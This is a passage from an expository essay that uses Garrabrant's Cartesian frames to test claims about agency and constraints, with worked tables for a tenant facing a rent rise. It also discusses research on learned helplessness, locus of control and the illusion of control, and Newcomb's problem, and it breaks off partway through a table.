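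The example also does not derive time from the table alone, because Garrabrant supplies the sequence of partitions. His result holds for any sequence of ever finer partitions, including ones that match no real order of events. Still, the table contains some evidence about the order. If we externalize the third digit first, the second digit remains unobservable, because Zoe's copying can still give it either value. Garrabrant wrote that he had only begun to explore the subject.

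### Finite factored sets

In May 2021 Garrabrant published a different approach, finite factored sets. In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant describes the motive as rescuing the concept of time from the causal loops that puzzles in decision theory create. The AI safety research podcast AXRP's episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces such a loop with chess. One player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which influences the opponent's. The new theory aims to model such dependencies without assuming a basic notion of belief or agency.

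A finite set of worlds can be split into independent factors, so that picking one value for each factor determines exactly one world. The traveller's four worlds split into umbrella and weather, or equally well into umbrella and match (whether the umbrella suits the weather), because umbrella and match together determine the weather. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value, and one variable comes before another, or at the same time, if its history lies inside the other's. The weather therefore comes before the match if the factors are umbrella and weather, but after it if they are umbrella and match.

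We can use probabilities to choose between them. Suppose that it rains on 90% of days, and that the blind traveller takes the umbrella on 80% of days whatever the weather. Umbrella and weather are then statistically independent, but umbrella and match are not, because taking the umbrella makes a match far more likely. So umbrella and weather are the factors, and the weather comes before the match. We get this order from the probabilities, without specifying a sequence of moments. But a factored set has no rows belonging to an agent, so we would have to add a frame to find out which of these facts the traveller could force.

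## Does treating a constraint as changeable let an agent force more?

Pace's second claim is that people have less agency the more they describe the future as something they can't change, and more agency the more they treat constraints as things to fight. A Cartesian frame has no entry for a person's attitude, so we can't test the claim until we decide how the attitude changes the frame's table. It might remove a row or a column, or move the boundary between the agent and the environment. Some of these changes support Pace's claim and others contradict it.

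### A tenant and a rent rise

A landlord tells a tenant that the rent will rise. The tenant can pay the increase or contest it, and if the tenant contests it, the landlord either yields or refuses. The three possible worlds are an undisputed rise (i), the old rent (k) and a rise after a dispute (d).

| | landlord yields | landlord refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **pay** | i | i |
| **contest** | k | d |

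The columns describe how the landlord would respond to a dispute, so they make no difference if the tenant pays.

Suppose "pay" is the only row. The tenant can ensure the four facts that contain i, but all four are inevitable, so the tenant controls nothing. Adding the row "contest" lets the tenant ensure one more fact, {k, d}. This is the negation of {i}, so the tenant now controls whether the rise is disputed.

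The tenant still doesn't control the rent. The fact that the old rent stays is {k}, and the tenant can't force it because the landlord may refuse, so no row lies inside {k}. The tenant can only prevent it, by paying. So if treating the rise as changeable means gaining the row "contest", Pace is right that the tenant can force more, but the tenant can only force a dispute, not its result.

### Commit, assume, externalize, internalize

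*Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing*, the tenth post in Garrabrant's series, defines four operations that turn one frame into another. Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame.

1. To commit is to keep some set B of rows and delete the others. The new frame is (B, E, ·).
2. To assume is to keep some set F of columns and delete the others. The new frame is (A, F, ·).
3. To externalize is to sort the rows into groups and let the environment pick the group. The agent decides in advance which row to use from each group. A new row is therefore a function q that picks one row q(b) from every group b, a new column is a pair (b, e), and the cell where they meet contains q(b)·e.
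4. To internalize is to sort the columns into groups and let the agent pick the group. A new row is a pair (f, a) of a group and an old row, a new column is a function q that picks one column q(f) from every group f, and the cell contains a·q(f).

If "pay" and "contest" are separate groups, externalizing leaves the tenant with one row, which contains i, i, k and d. The choice between paying and contesting now belongs to the environment. If "yields" and "refuses" are separate groups, internalizing produces four rows and one column, with i, i, k and d in separate rows. This agent chooses both the tenant's action and the landlord's response.

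Garrabrant also defines versions of all four operations that start from facts. To externalize whether it rains, for example, we put two rows in the same group if they match on rain in every column. A commenter on the post points out that this doesn't change the blind traveller's table. The traveller has no control over whether it rains, so both rows match on rain in every column. They form a single group, which gives the environment nothing new to choose.

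The result is different if we first internalize the rain, so that the traveller picks the weather as well as the umbrella, and then externalize it. The weather returns to the environment, but the traveller now has a separate umbrella choice for each kind of weather. According to the same comment, rain is observable in this frame. The two steps turn the blind traveller's frame into that of the traveller at the window, and the number of ensurable facts goes from seven to fifteen and then to nine. No window has been added, so a change in the table is not evidence that the traveller has changed.

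### What the operations do to ensurable facts

For frames with at least one row and one column, committing and externalizing never add an ensurable fact, and assuming and internalizing never remove one. For committing and assuming, this follows from the earlier rule that adding rows or removing columns never removes an ensurable fact. The proofs below for externalizing and internalizing, the two formulas after them and the counts for the tenant are this report's own. *Time in Cartesian Frames* has a related result, that agents never gain controllable facts as they externalize their past choices.

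- Externalize: suppose the new row q lies inside S. Then q(b)·e is in S for every group b and every column e. Take any one group b. The old row q(b) lies inside S, so S was already ensurable.
- Internalize: suppose the old row a lies inside S. Take any group f. In the new row (f, a), every cell contains a·e for some column e in f, and all of these worlds are in S. So S is still ensurable.

Both proofs pick a group, so the frame must not be empty. Externalizing a table with no rows gives an agent with one row and no cells, so the agent counts as ensuring everything.

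The same reasoning gives exact results for externalizing and internalizing. After externalizing, S is ensurable exactly when every group contains a row that lies inside S. After internalizing, S is ensurable exactly when some row lies inside S throughout at least one group of columns. With ∩ for "ensurable in all of these" and ∪ for "ensurable in at least one of these":

Ensure(External^B(C)) = ∩ over groups b of Ensure(Commit^b(C))

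Ensure(Internal^F(C)) = ∪ over groups f of Ensure(Assume^f(C))

So an agent that externalizes a choice keeps only what it could still ensure after every possible commitment. An agent that internalizes something gets whatever it could ensure after at least one of the possible assumptions. For the tenant, the counts out of eight facts are:

| Change to the tenant's table | Ensurable | Controllable | Control over the rent |
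|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | no |
| Commit to paying | 4 | 0 | no |
| Commit to contesting | 2 | 0 | no |
| Externalize the tenant's choice | 1 | 0 | no |
| Assume the landlord refuses | 6 | 4 | no |
| Assume the landlord yields | 6 | 4 | yes |
| Internalize the landlord's response | 7 | 6 | yes |

### "The rent is going to go up"

Suppose the tenant says, "The rent is going to go up, and I can't change that." Pace has this kind of statement in mind, and the fact in question is {i, d}. Two simple changes to the table would each make the statement true.

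The tenant can commit to the fact, which in Garrabrant's version means keeping only the rows that lie inside it. "Pay" stays and "contest" goes. The tenant can instead assume the fact, which means keeping only the columns that lie inside it. "Landlord refuses" stays and "landlord yields" goes:

| | landlord refuses |
|---|---|
| **pay** | i |
| **contest** | d |

The rise is inevitable in both tables, and the tenant would be correct to call it unchangeable. Ruling out the tenant's own options (committing) lowers the number of facts the tenant can ensure from five to four, while ruling out environment states (assuming) raises it to six. If agency is measured by ensurable facts, Pace's claim that such statements reduce a person's agency is therefore true of committing but false of assuming.

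The increase is of little use to the tenant. The only new fact that a tenant who is sure of the landlord's refusal can force is {d}, a lost dispute. If we leave out inevitable facts, the count stays at four, because {d} joins the list and {i, d}, which is now inevitable, leaves it.

The reverse change is more awkward for Pace, because his measure of agency conflicts with his advice about constraints. If this tenant stops taking the refusal for granted and restores the column "landlord yields", the tenant is surely treating a constraint as changeable. Most people would think the tenant's prospects had improved, since the old rent is possible again, but the tenant can now ensure five facts instead of six. I think the advice is more sensible, and the measure is at fault because it counts only guarantees.

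The tenant might also mean "I know myself, and I never make a fuss." This tenant treats whether they will pay or contest as a fact about the world to be discovered. The closest operation is externalizing, after which the tenant can force only the trivial fact that one of the three worlds will happen. They can't guarantee even an undisputed rise, which a tenant who commits to paying can guarantee.

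There is an obvious objection to the result about commitment, which is that commitments often help people. A tenant who publicly and irrevocably pledges to contest may frighten the landlord into yielding. But if that works, pledging is itself one of the tenant's options, and its row should already be in the table:

| | would yield without a pledge | would refuse without a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **pay** | i | i |
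| **contest** | k | d |
| **pledge to contest** | k | k |

Before making the pledge, the tenant can ensure six facts, including {k}. Afterwards only the last row remains, and the tenant can ensure four. The pledge is a good choice because it uses power the tenant already had to secure the old rent. A table without the pledge would have left out some of what the tenant could do from the start.

Assuming that the landlord will yield gives the tenant control over the rent, but whether the assumption is justified depends on the landlord. Garrabrant shows that an assumption by the agent is the same operation as a commitment by the environment, described from the agent's side. If the landlord signs a promise to yield to any dispute, this deletes a row from the landlord's table, and the tenant may delete the matching column from the tenant's own. The tenant can then ensure six facts instead of five,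 and the landlord two instead of three. Without the promise, or some other good reason to rule out a refusal, the tenant can still delete the column on paper, but the landlord can still refuse.

### Imagining a fact false

The first part of Pace's third claim, which doesn't depend on logic or mathematics, is that people have no agency over a fact they can't imagine being false. The closest equivalent in a frame is a table in which no cell makes the fact false. The fact is then inevitable, so it is ensurable but not controllable, except in degenerate tables. This part of the claim is therefore correct for control, and it fails only for ensurable facts that "force" was not meant to cover.

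The converse fails. Suppose the tenant has only the row "pay" but starts to imagine that the landlord might have a change of heart and withdraw the rise:

| | rise stands | landlord withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| **pay** | i | k |

The undisputed rise is no longer inevitable, but the tenant has gained no control, because there is still only one row. The number of facts the tenant can ensure has fallen from four to two, and the tenant, who could count on i before, can't count on either world now.

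The same thought does more damage to a tenant who already knows about contesting:

| | would yield | would refuse | withdraws the rise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **pay** | i | i | k |
| **contest** | k | d | k |

Both rows now contain k, so they overlap, and the tenant controls nothing. The ensurable facts drop from five to three. The tenant can't influence this event, just as the traveller couldn't influence the meteor. Although this event is welcome, by the measure of forced facts it reduces the tenant's agency as much as a catastrophe would.

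To control a fact, an agent needs one whole row in which the fact is true and another in which it is false. The row "contest" supplies the false row for {i}, the undisputed rise. It doesn't for {i, d}, the rise itself, because {i, d} is false only in the cell where the landlord yields. A tenant who knows about contesting can imagine bringing about the old rent, but still can't force it.

Pace also wrote of constraints that he could *fight* to change, which suggests he was thinking of new rows. He didn't say that imagining a fact false is enough. A person who only hopes that the landlord will relent no longer treats the rent rise as certain, but isn't fighting it.

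### The table a person believes in and the true one

So far we have let the tenant's thoughts change the table. But thinking that the landlord will yield doesn't make the landlord yield, so we need two tables, one with the options and environment states that the tenant believes exist, and one with those that actually exist. Garrabrant's definition allows either, which may be why they are so easy to confuse.

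Suppose the true table is the original one, with "pay" and "contest" as rows and "yields" and "refuses" as columns. A tenant who has never heard of contesting a rise believes the table has only the "pay" row, and so expects to control nothing, even though this tenant actually controls whether the rise is disputed. Another tenant, who knows about contesting and is convinced that the landlord will yield, wrongly expects to control the rent.

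If a person's believed table is correct except for some missing rows, the results about rows and columns imply that they either underestimate what they can ensure or get it right. If it is correct except for some missing columns, they either overestimate what they can ensure or get it right. Imaginary rows can lead to overestimates, and imaginary columns to underestimates. A believed table can also lack both true rows and true columns. Suppose the tenant could leave the flat, which guarantees a fourth world, m. A tenant who overlooks this option and is sure that the landlord will yield wrongly believes that {k} is ensurable and {m} isn't.

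Neither kind of mistake is always worse. Suppose the rent rise costs the tenant 600 a year, and losing a dispute over it adds 200 in fees. If the landlord yields with probability p, contesting costs 800 × (1 − p) on average, so it is better than paying when p is above 1/4. A pessimist who is certain the landlord will refuse never contests, and so loses 200 on average compared with contesting if p is 0.5. An optimist who is certain the landlord will yield always contests, and so loses 120 on average compared with paying if p is 0.1. The tenant needs to know something about how likely the landlord is to yield to tell whether treating the rise as changeable is the better choice.

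Decision theory has a similar distinction. The paper *Cartesian Frames* discusses Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds. A small world contains the acts, states and outcomes that a person can keep in mind, while a larger world may contain distinctions the person lacks the concepts to consider. The problem is how to guarantee that the best act in the small world would also be the best in the larger one. The paper mentions James Joyce's approach of refining the decision problem step by step, and predicts that frames will help with moving between levels of detail.

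But refinement wouldn't help the tenant who has never heard of contesting. Changing the level of detail only relabels the table's cells, so it can't add the missing row for "contest". The tenant has to discover that option, as the driver discovered the country road.

The missing row may not belong in the true table at all. Garrabrant describes the rows as ways the agent can choose to be, and one might say that nobody can choose an option they have never thought of. On this reading, learning that tenants may contest a rent rise adds a row to the true table as well as to the believed one, and imagination is a real source of power. Pace's claims are strongest on this reading.

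Ordinary usage seems to support the opposite reading. A friend might reasonably tell the tenant, "You could have contested it, you just didn't think of it," which implies that the option existed but the tenant didn't notice it. On that reading, imagining an alternative reveals power the person already had and lets them use it. The theory can't determine which reading is right, because it starts from a set of options without explaining what makes something an option. Whether people who adopt a more defiant attitude actually discover more options is a question for psychology.

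Either way, a new attitude can't add or remove columns in the true table unless it affects the surroundings. The tenant's confidence may change the landlord's mind if the landlord notices it, but then it works as something the tenant does, like the pledge.

### Who decides where the agent ends?

Counting the landlord's response as part of the agent also gives the agent control over the rent. This enlarged agent can ensure seven of the eight facts, but these are the facts that the tenant and the landlord could ensure if they chose together. The calculation therefore measures their joint power and doesn't show that the tenant can do more alone.

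Yet we often count several decision-makers as one agent. *Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a corporation, where the agents can be the corporation itself, its sales and finance departments, or its individual employees, depending on the level of description. The paper calls the smaller agents subagents of the larger ones. An assistant who works in sales might be a subagent of that department and of the whole corporation, but not of finance.

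Formally, C is a subagent of D if there is a table Z, with one of D's options in each cell, such that C is equivalent to the frame that results from playing Z to select D's option and then playing D. In Z, C's agent picks the row and the rest of D's agent picks the column. The option in the chosen cell, combined with a state of D's environment, determines a world. The environment for C's agent therefore consists of the rest of D's agent and D's environment.

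The paper proves that every subagent relation breaks into two simpler steps. In effect, the larger agent first commits to some of its options and then externalizes part of the remaining choice. Neither step lets the agent ensure any new facts, so, leaving aside tables without rows or columns, a subagent can ensure only what the larger agent can.

A constraint on a subagent need not be a constraint on the whole agent. Suppose the landlord is a company, and the tenant phones the clerk who sent the letter. The clerk truthfully says they can't do anything about the rise. No row of the clerk's table guarantees the old rent, so the clerk is right to treat the rise as fixed. The company's board would be mistaken to do the same, because the company can withdraw the rise whenever it likes.

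In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit discusses such nested agents and says he would like mathematics that can describe a larger agent gaining agency at its subagents' expense. He calls Cartesian frames a good attempt in roughly this direction, but finds them better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. In his example, frames show the subagents' loss but not the larger agent's gain. If the company forbids its clerks to offer discounts, each clerk's table loses a row, but the company's table stays the same because it already included every option in which the clerks offer no discounts. The theory already treated the company as free to choose its clerks' behaviour, so the company's gain doesn't appear.

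Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency depends on commitments made beforehand. They use "agency" to mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which differs from Pace's meaning. Their "reference frame", which isn't a Cartesian frame, consists of four commitments: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables determine whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

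To illustrate the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what the person acts and perceives with, or an object in the surroundings. They also cite work by Nan Jiang on learning algorithms that use a neural network. One can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice changes quantities such as the best policy.

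Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees. An observer can say that its goal is to set the room to that temperature, and can just as easily say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle. They discuss one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which asks how useful it is to explain the system in terms of goals.

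Of these four commitments, the boundary matters most for Pace's measure, because the list of ensurable facts changes whenever the boundary does. A Cartesian frame contains no goals, and it assumes that the agent is the source of its choices. Abel and colleagues support their thesis with philosophical arguments and leave a formal proof to later work. The tenant's table already gives a small proof for the boundary, since the tenant can ensure five facts alone and seven with the landlord's response included.

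Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of these commitments arbitrary, while leaving open which principles for making it are defensible. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the boundary. Suppose the tenant has a neighbour who received the same letter, and the landlord will give way only if both of them contest the rise. The tenant's table is then:

| | neighbour contests | neighbour pays |
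|---|---|---|
| **pay** | i | i |
| **contest** | k | d |

This table has the same cells as the one with the landlord's two responses, so the two situations are mathematically the same. Internalizing the neighbour's choice gives an agent who controls the tenant's rent, just as internalizing the landlord's response did. But the two tenants can meet, agree on a plan and carry it out, and once they do, we can reasonably treat them as one agent. The tenant and the landlord have made no such agreement, and their interests give them little reason to. Neither table shows this difference between the people involved. If the tenant gets the neighbour's firm promise to contest, the column "neighbour pays" disappears from the true table, and the tenant can force the old rent.

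## Does treating constraints as changeable give people more power?

A tenant who learns that tenants may contest a rent rise gains an option, or at least notices one. But we can't use a Cartesian frame to determine whether people who treat constraints as changeable find more options than people who don't, because that depends on how people behave. Pace bases his answer on his own life.

### Stepping outside one's surroundings

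In his review, Pace wrote that it had the same idea as an essay he had posted earlier in the year, *“Taking your environment as object” vs “Being subject to your environment”* (Pace 2021). In his sense, people are "subject" to their surroundings when they live by the local assumptions without noticing them, and take their surroundings "as object" when they look at them from outside.

A friend of Pace's who had lived outside the city for over a year went back for a visit and noticed for the first time that things about it made her feel pressured. People quitting organisations told him plainly what was good and bad about the organisations, and no longer seemed to feel they had to balance every criticism with a compliment.

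Pace's other example is a very restrictive diet that he had thought was healthy. After his workload became unpredictable, he crashed several times from eating too little. When he allowed himself more foods, he realised at the first bite that he had really been following the diet to make himself disciplined. He had avoided this thought because the diet was easier to bear if it seemed to have special benefits.

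Pace describes four ways to gain this kind of distance: leaving, imagining how a stranger would see the place, assuming the place is hostile, and taking a break. For his own break, he cut his screen use by at least a factor of ten for two weeks in January.

These examples give only limited support to his claim about power. The friend had already left the city when she saw it differently, so her new view can't explain how she found the option of leaving. The diet was Pace's own rule, and seeing this let him drop it. But by his account, the belief that made the diet look necessary had also helped him keep to it, so treating a constraint as fixed can help someone do something difficult.

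A reader of the essay told a story about their son playing musical chairs in his second year of primary school. The boy worked out how the game went, then took a chair from the discarded pile. He had found an option that all the other children had missed, but the adults disqualified him. Another reader habitually asks how else a new situation could be, which version would be best, and "can I make that happen?" Distance helps people imagine alternatives, but whether they can make them happen depends on the people who enforce the rules.

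### Kegan's subject and object

The vocabulary goes back to Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, who set out his theory in *The Evolving Self* (1982). For Kegan, we are subject to whatever shapes our experience when we can't step back from it. It becomes object once we can reflect on it and do something about it. A small child acts on impulses that an older child can hold back. Someone whose decisions follow what friends and family expect may later learn to weigh those expectations against other things. Kegan describes growing up as a series of such shifts.

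Pace doesn't name Kegan in the essay. In the comments, one participant recalls "take environment as object" as a phrase in local use, and another connects the essay to developmental psychology, so the terms may well have reached Pace second-hand. He also applies them mostly to places, institutions and rules, whereas Kegan's examples are mostly parts of a person's own mind and relationships.

Seeing a thing clearly doesn't make it changeable in either version. Someone who examines a rent rise may discover that the landlord is bluffing, or that the lease allows the rise and no court would stop it. Pace's review goes further than his essay here because it recommends treating constraints as things to fight, and a person can examine a constraint without expecting to overcome it.

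### Flint's criticism of the agent model

Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, argues that picturing people as agents can itself do them harm. He criticises the usual model, in which an agent and its environment exchange actions and observations. The environment changes over time, but the agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, stays the same. Flint lists twelve mistakes that can follow, several of them about how people see themselves and each other:

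- A person who has caused harm blames something unchangeable inside, and struggles against it when they could simply act differently.
- A person with a tax return to file sees no cost in waiting, because the policy that recommends filing today will still recommend it tomorrow. In fact the person may forget, and each delay strengthens the habit of delaying.
- A person whom someone else has harmed assumes that the other can't change, and so fights when it might have been possible to negotiate.

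In a comment, Gordon Seidoh Worley found it ironic that thinking of people as agents should leave them with less agency. He suggested that people gain agency as they let themselves see more things as changeable, and linked this to developmental psychology. Flint agreed, and proposed that thinking of people as "Cartesian agents" causes a lack of power, though he wasn't sure whether agency and power are the same thing.

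So Flint and Pace agree that people lose power by taking too much as fixed. The word "Cartesian" makes their disagreement look larger than it is. Flint wrote that he hadn't yet read Garrabrant's posts on Cartesian frames, and he objects to the fixed policy. A frame doesn't need one, because one of its rows can be "become someone who files early". In *Beware over use of the agent model*, an essay from the day before, Flint argued that relying on any single way of seeing is dangerous, regardless of the agent model's particular faults.

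Pace and Flint do disagree about fighting. Pace wants people to fight constraints, and he lists assuming hostility as one way to see them. Flint thinks people are often too ready to fight because they assume the other side can't change. If the constraint is another person's decision, Flint advises trying to talk first, which would probably be a good idea for the tenant.

They also differ about what it is useful to see as changeable. Pace is thinking of obstacles, which people would like to be able to move. Flint's tax example concerns something the person was relying on, their own future behaviour. Suppose there are three possible worlds, in which the person files today, files tomorrow or misses the deadline. If they are certain to remember tomorrow, they can ensure six of the eight facts, and the return will be on time whatever they do today. Once they admit that they might forget, they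 can ensure only five, and only filing today guarantees that the return is on time. By treating one more thing as changeable, they correctly conclude that they have less power, and they also gain a reason to file today.

### Learned helplessness

Flint's cases are invented and Pace's are anecdotes, but psychologists have run experiments on a related problem. Animals and people sometimes fail to use options they have.

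In 1967, Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman reported that dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks in a different box, although they only had to jump over a low hurdle. Seligman and Steven Maier then tested whether the shocks or the lack of control was responsible. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each of these had a partner that received the same shocks but could not end them, and a third group received no shocks. Only the dogs that could not end their shocks later failed to learn to escape. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) reviewed the explanations for such results and proposed that the animals had stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did mattered.

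"Control" has a precise meaning in this research. An animal has control over an outcome if some act changes its probability:

P(outcome | act) ≠ P(outcome | no act)

The psychologists' definition of control requires much less than Garrabrant's. Suppose a shock ends 60% of the time if a dog presses a panel and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The dog has some control in the psychologists' sense, but it can't force the shock to end.

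Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, reversed their explanation and now hold that passivity is the default response to prolonged shocks, and that what animals learn is that they have control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe the evidence, most of it from male rats that could end tail shocks by turning a wheel. Prolonged shocks strongly activate serotonin cells in the brainstem, which makes a rat more fearful and worse at escaping. If turning the wheel ends the shock, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells.

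In two experiments, researchers separated having control from registering it. When they switched off the prefrontal area during controllable shocks, the rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as other rats but later behaved as though they had never had control. In the other experiment, they used a drug to activate the same area in rats whose wheels did nothing, and the rats later escaped normally.

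The rats that escaped later were those whose brains had responded as if they had control, whether or not they did, which seems to support Pace. But the drug gave the rats with useless wheels no power over the shocks in the first session, and they still received every one. It helped them only later, in a box that had a way out.

Real control has lasting effects too. Rats that experienced it at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. But having had control can also lead to wasted effort. In the original experiments, dogs that had been able to end the shocks pressed the panel more than other dogs when later shocks couldn't be stopped by pressing it.

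How far any of this applies to people is uncertain. Control didn't protect female rats, although they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, and Baratta and colleagues call their extension to human therapy speculative. *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021) provides some direct evidence in humans. After repeated exposure to sounds they couldn't control, participants made less effort to avoid a new unpleasant one. Although the title refers to perceived control, their efforts recovered when a further task gave them actual control.

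If people resemble the rats in this respect, someone who has been through a long run of uncontrollable trouble may be overlooking ways out that now exist. That is a good reason to check constraints again, but a weaker reason to adopt a new attitude, because apart from brain interventions, the experience of doing something that worked was what made the animals try again.

### Do people who believe in their own control do better?

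Julian Rotter developed the concept of locus of control in the 1950s. According to *The Internal–External Locus of Control Short Scale–4 (IE-4)*, people with an internal locus generally believe that they control the events in their lives, and people with an external locus believe that fate or powerful others do. Pace's attitude towards constraints would probably score as internal.

*Locus of control and subjective well-being* (2022) uses Australian surveys that follow the same people over time. A locus of control one standard deviation more internal was associated with life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher and mental health 0.12 higher, after adjustment for income, employment, relationships and other circumstances. The difference in satisfaction is modest, but about as large as the difference between employed and unemployed people in the same analysis.

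A correlation between believing in one's control and being satisfied with life doesn't show that the belief makes life better. People with savings and a secure job have more actual control, so the same correlation would appear if people simply judged their control accurately. Good luck could also make someone both more satisfied and more confident. When researchers compare different people, inherited temperament may contribute too. *Does Believing in Fate Facilitate Active or Avoidant Coping* cites estimates that genes account for around 30% of the variation in locus of control.

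Even if believing that constraints are changeable makes people happier, it doesn't necessarily give them more power. A tenant who thinks the rent is up to them may feel better and still pay the higher rent.

### The illusion of control

Pace's advice might also do harm if it led people to see control where there is none. For decades, psychologists thought that just having a choice could create this illusion. In Ellen Langer's 1975 lottery experiment, people who chose their own tickets wanted $8.67 on average to sell them back, while people with assigned tickets wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

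Langer's result has held up poorly in later work. The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried and failed to replicate Langer's findings and related ones in four experiments. *Click’n’Roll* reports a test with real money that found no evidence of illusory control over either how chance plays out or which lottery one enters. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, point out that Langer's participants may simply have liked the tickets they picked, or dreaded selling a winner.

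Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first nine, people who chose lottery numbers or identical-looking chocolates expected no better results than people who had no choice. To check that their measures could detect a difference, the researchers then compared choices that made no difference with choices that did. In the lottery, participants could bet up to $0.50 on a number, and for the chocolates, they imagined getting one and rated how satisfied they would be on a scale from 1 to 9:

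| | With a choice | Without a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bet, all numbers equally likely to win | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Bet, chances from 10% to 60% | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Satisfaction, unlabelled chocolates | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Satisfaction, labelled chocolates | 7.84 | 6.04 |

The differences in the first and third rows are small enough to be chance. Choosers expected more when they knew what each option would bring. The number of options doesn't explain this, because they saw six chocolates with or without labels.

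One result did look like an illusion, but Klusowski and colleagues suspected that choosing didn't cause it. When one of three boxes held a prize, people who chose a box put its chance of winning at 35.6% on average, while people who were assigned a box said 32.1%. If a few people believe from the start that the middle box is luckier, they will pick it when they can, which raises the average among choosers without changing anyone's mind. In support of this, people who had chosen gave their favourite box no higher a chance than people who hadn't gave theirs.

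*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the three-box experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave the boxes unequal chances was 20.7% before any selection, 22.0% after choosing a box and 22.2% after being assigned one. The data were 50 times as likely under the hypothesis that choosing and being assigned a box have the same effect as under the hypothesis that their effects differ.

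About a fifth of the participants therefore held a false belief about the boxes, whether or not they had a choice. These people tended to be more superstitious. Compared with non-gamblers, high-risk gamblers had 1.78 times the odds of holding such a belief, and recreational gamblers had 0.66 times the odds. This is a correlation, so we can't tell from it whether false beliefs lead to problem gambling or the reverse.

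The experiments remove one worry about Pace's advice, since giving people options doesn't seem to persuade them that they have powers they lack. But the gambles were small and one-off, and Monson and colleagues acknowledge that a choice might have more effect in a longer or more involving task. The experimenters also didn't try to change how participants thought about constraints.

### Looking for options without expecting them to work

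The evidence therefore gives reasonable but indirect support for looking for unnoticed options. After a period without control, animals, and to some extent people, leave real ways out unused, and they recover when they find that their actions make a difference. The case for believing that constraints will give way is much weaker. It rests mainly on a correlation that would exist even if the belief had no effect, and the gambling results are some reason for caution. None of these experiments assigned people to treat their constraints as changeable and then measured how much more they could do, so Pace's claim still lacks a direct test.

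The tenant can ask other tenants what happened when they faced a rent rise, even if they only think the rent might be negotiable. Suppose four of the ten who contested a rise kept their old rent, and none of the ten who paid without protest did. Contesting then seems to raise the chance of keeping the old rent from 0 to 40%, though the tenants who contested may have had stronger cases. With the costs from the earlier example, contesting is worthwhile above a 25% chance, so this tenant should probably contest. If only one in ten had succeeded, the tenant would do better to pay.

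## Can an agent have power over logical and mathematical facts?

Pace says his claim about facts that people can't imagine being false also applies to mathematics and logic. For most of mathematics, it doesn't help to imagine that the facts are different. But the result of an agent's own decision-making is one kind of mathematical fact that is in real dispute.

### A bet on a digit of pi

If W contains only logically possible worlds, every theorem is true in all of them. The set of worlds where a theorem is true is then W itself, which is inevitable, so no agent controls it. This also makes "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's last theorem the same fact.

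Probability theory has a similar problem, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. Real reasoners are uncertain about such facts and can reduce their uncertainty just by thinking.

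Suppose Dina must bet on whether this digit is even or odd, with no time to work it out. If only logically possible worlds count, her table has a single column, because the digit is what it is. One of her bets wins in that column and the other loses, so by the definitions she controls whether she wins. This overstates her power, since she can't tell which bet is which. We can correct it by letting W include the worlds that she can't yet rule out, even though half of them are impossible:

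| | digit even | digit odd |
|---|---|---|
| **bet on even** | win, even | lose, odd |
| **bet on odd** | lose, even | win, odd |

This table has the same form as the blind traveller's, with the digit in place of the weather. It is no longer inevitable that the digit is even, but no row guarantees or prevents it. With these four worlds, Dina can ensure twelve facts in the single-column table and seven in this one. Including the impossible worlds therefore represents her ignorance more accurately without giving her any power over the digit.

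If Dina calculates the digit before betting, she gains two rows, "bet on the true answer" and "bet against it". Her calculation makes the digit observable, like the window in the traveller example, and by Garrabrant's theorem she can't control what she observes. Getting better at mathematics therefore lets people respond to mathematical facts but not change them.

### Newcomb's problem

The best case for power over a logical fact comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time puts the million in box B if she predicts one-boxing, or leaves it empty if she predicts two-boxing,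 and then goes away.

The academic paper *Cartesian Frames* uses this problem to show what an ordinary decision table looks like, with one column for each thing the opaque box might contain:

| | box B full | box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| **one-box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **two-box** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent controls whether it takes box A, but not whether box B is full, because each row contains one world where the box is full and one where the box is empty. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column.

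Now suppose the predictor never makes mistakes, and build this into the table. Only one column is left:

| | prediction matches the choice |
|---|---|
| **one-box** | $1,000,000 |
| **two-box** | $1,000 |

Box B is full throughout one row and empty throughout the other, so the agent controls whether it is full. With the same four worlds in W, the number of ensurable facts rises from seven to twelve, and the number of controllable facts from two to eight. Cleo's table had the same form once she learned that the wiring copied her setting, but here the predictor finished before the agent chose.

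If the predictor can make mistakes, we need a column for them:

| | prediction right | prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **one-box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
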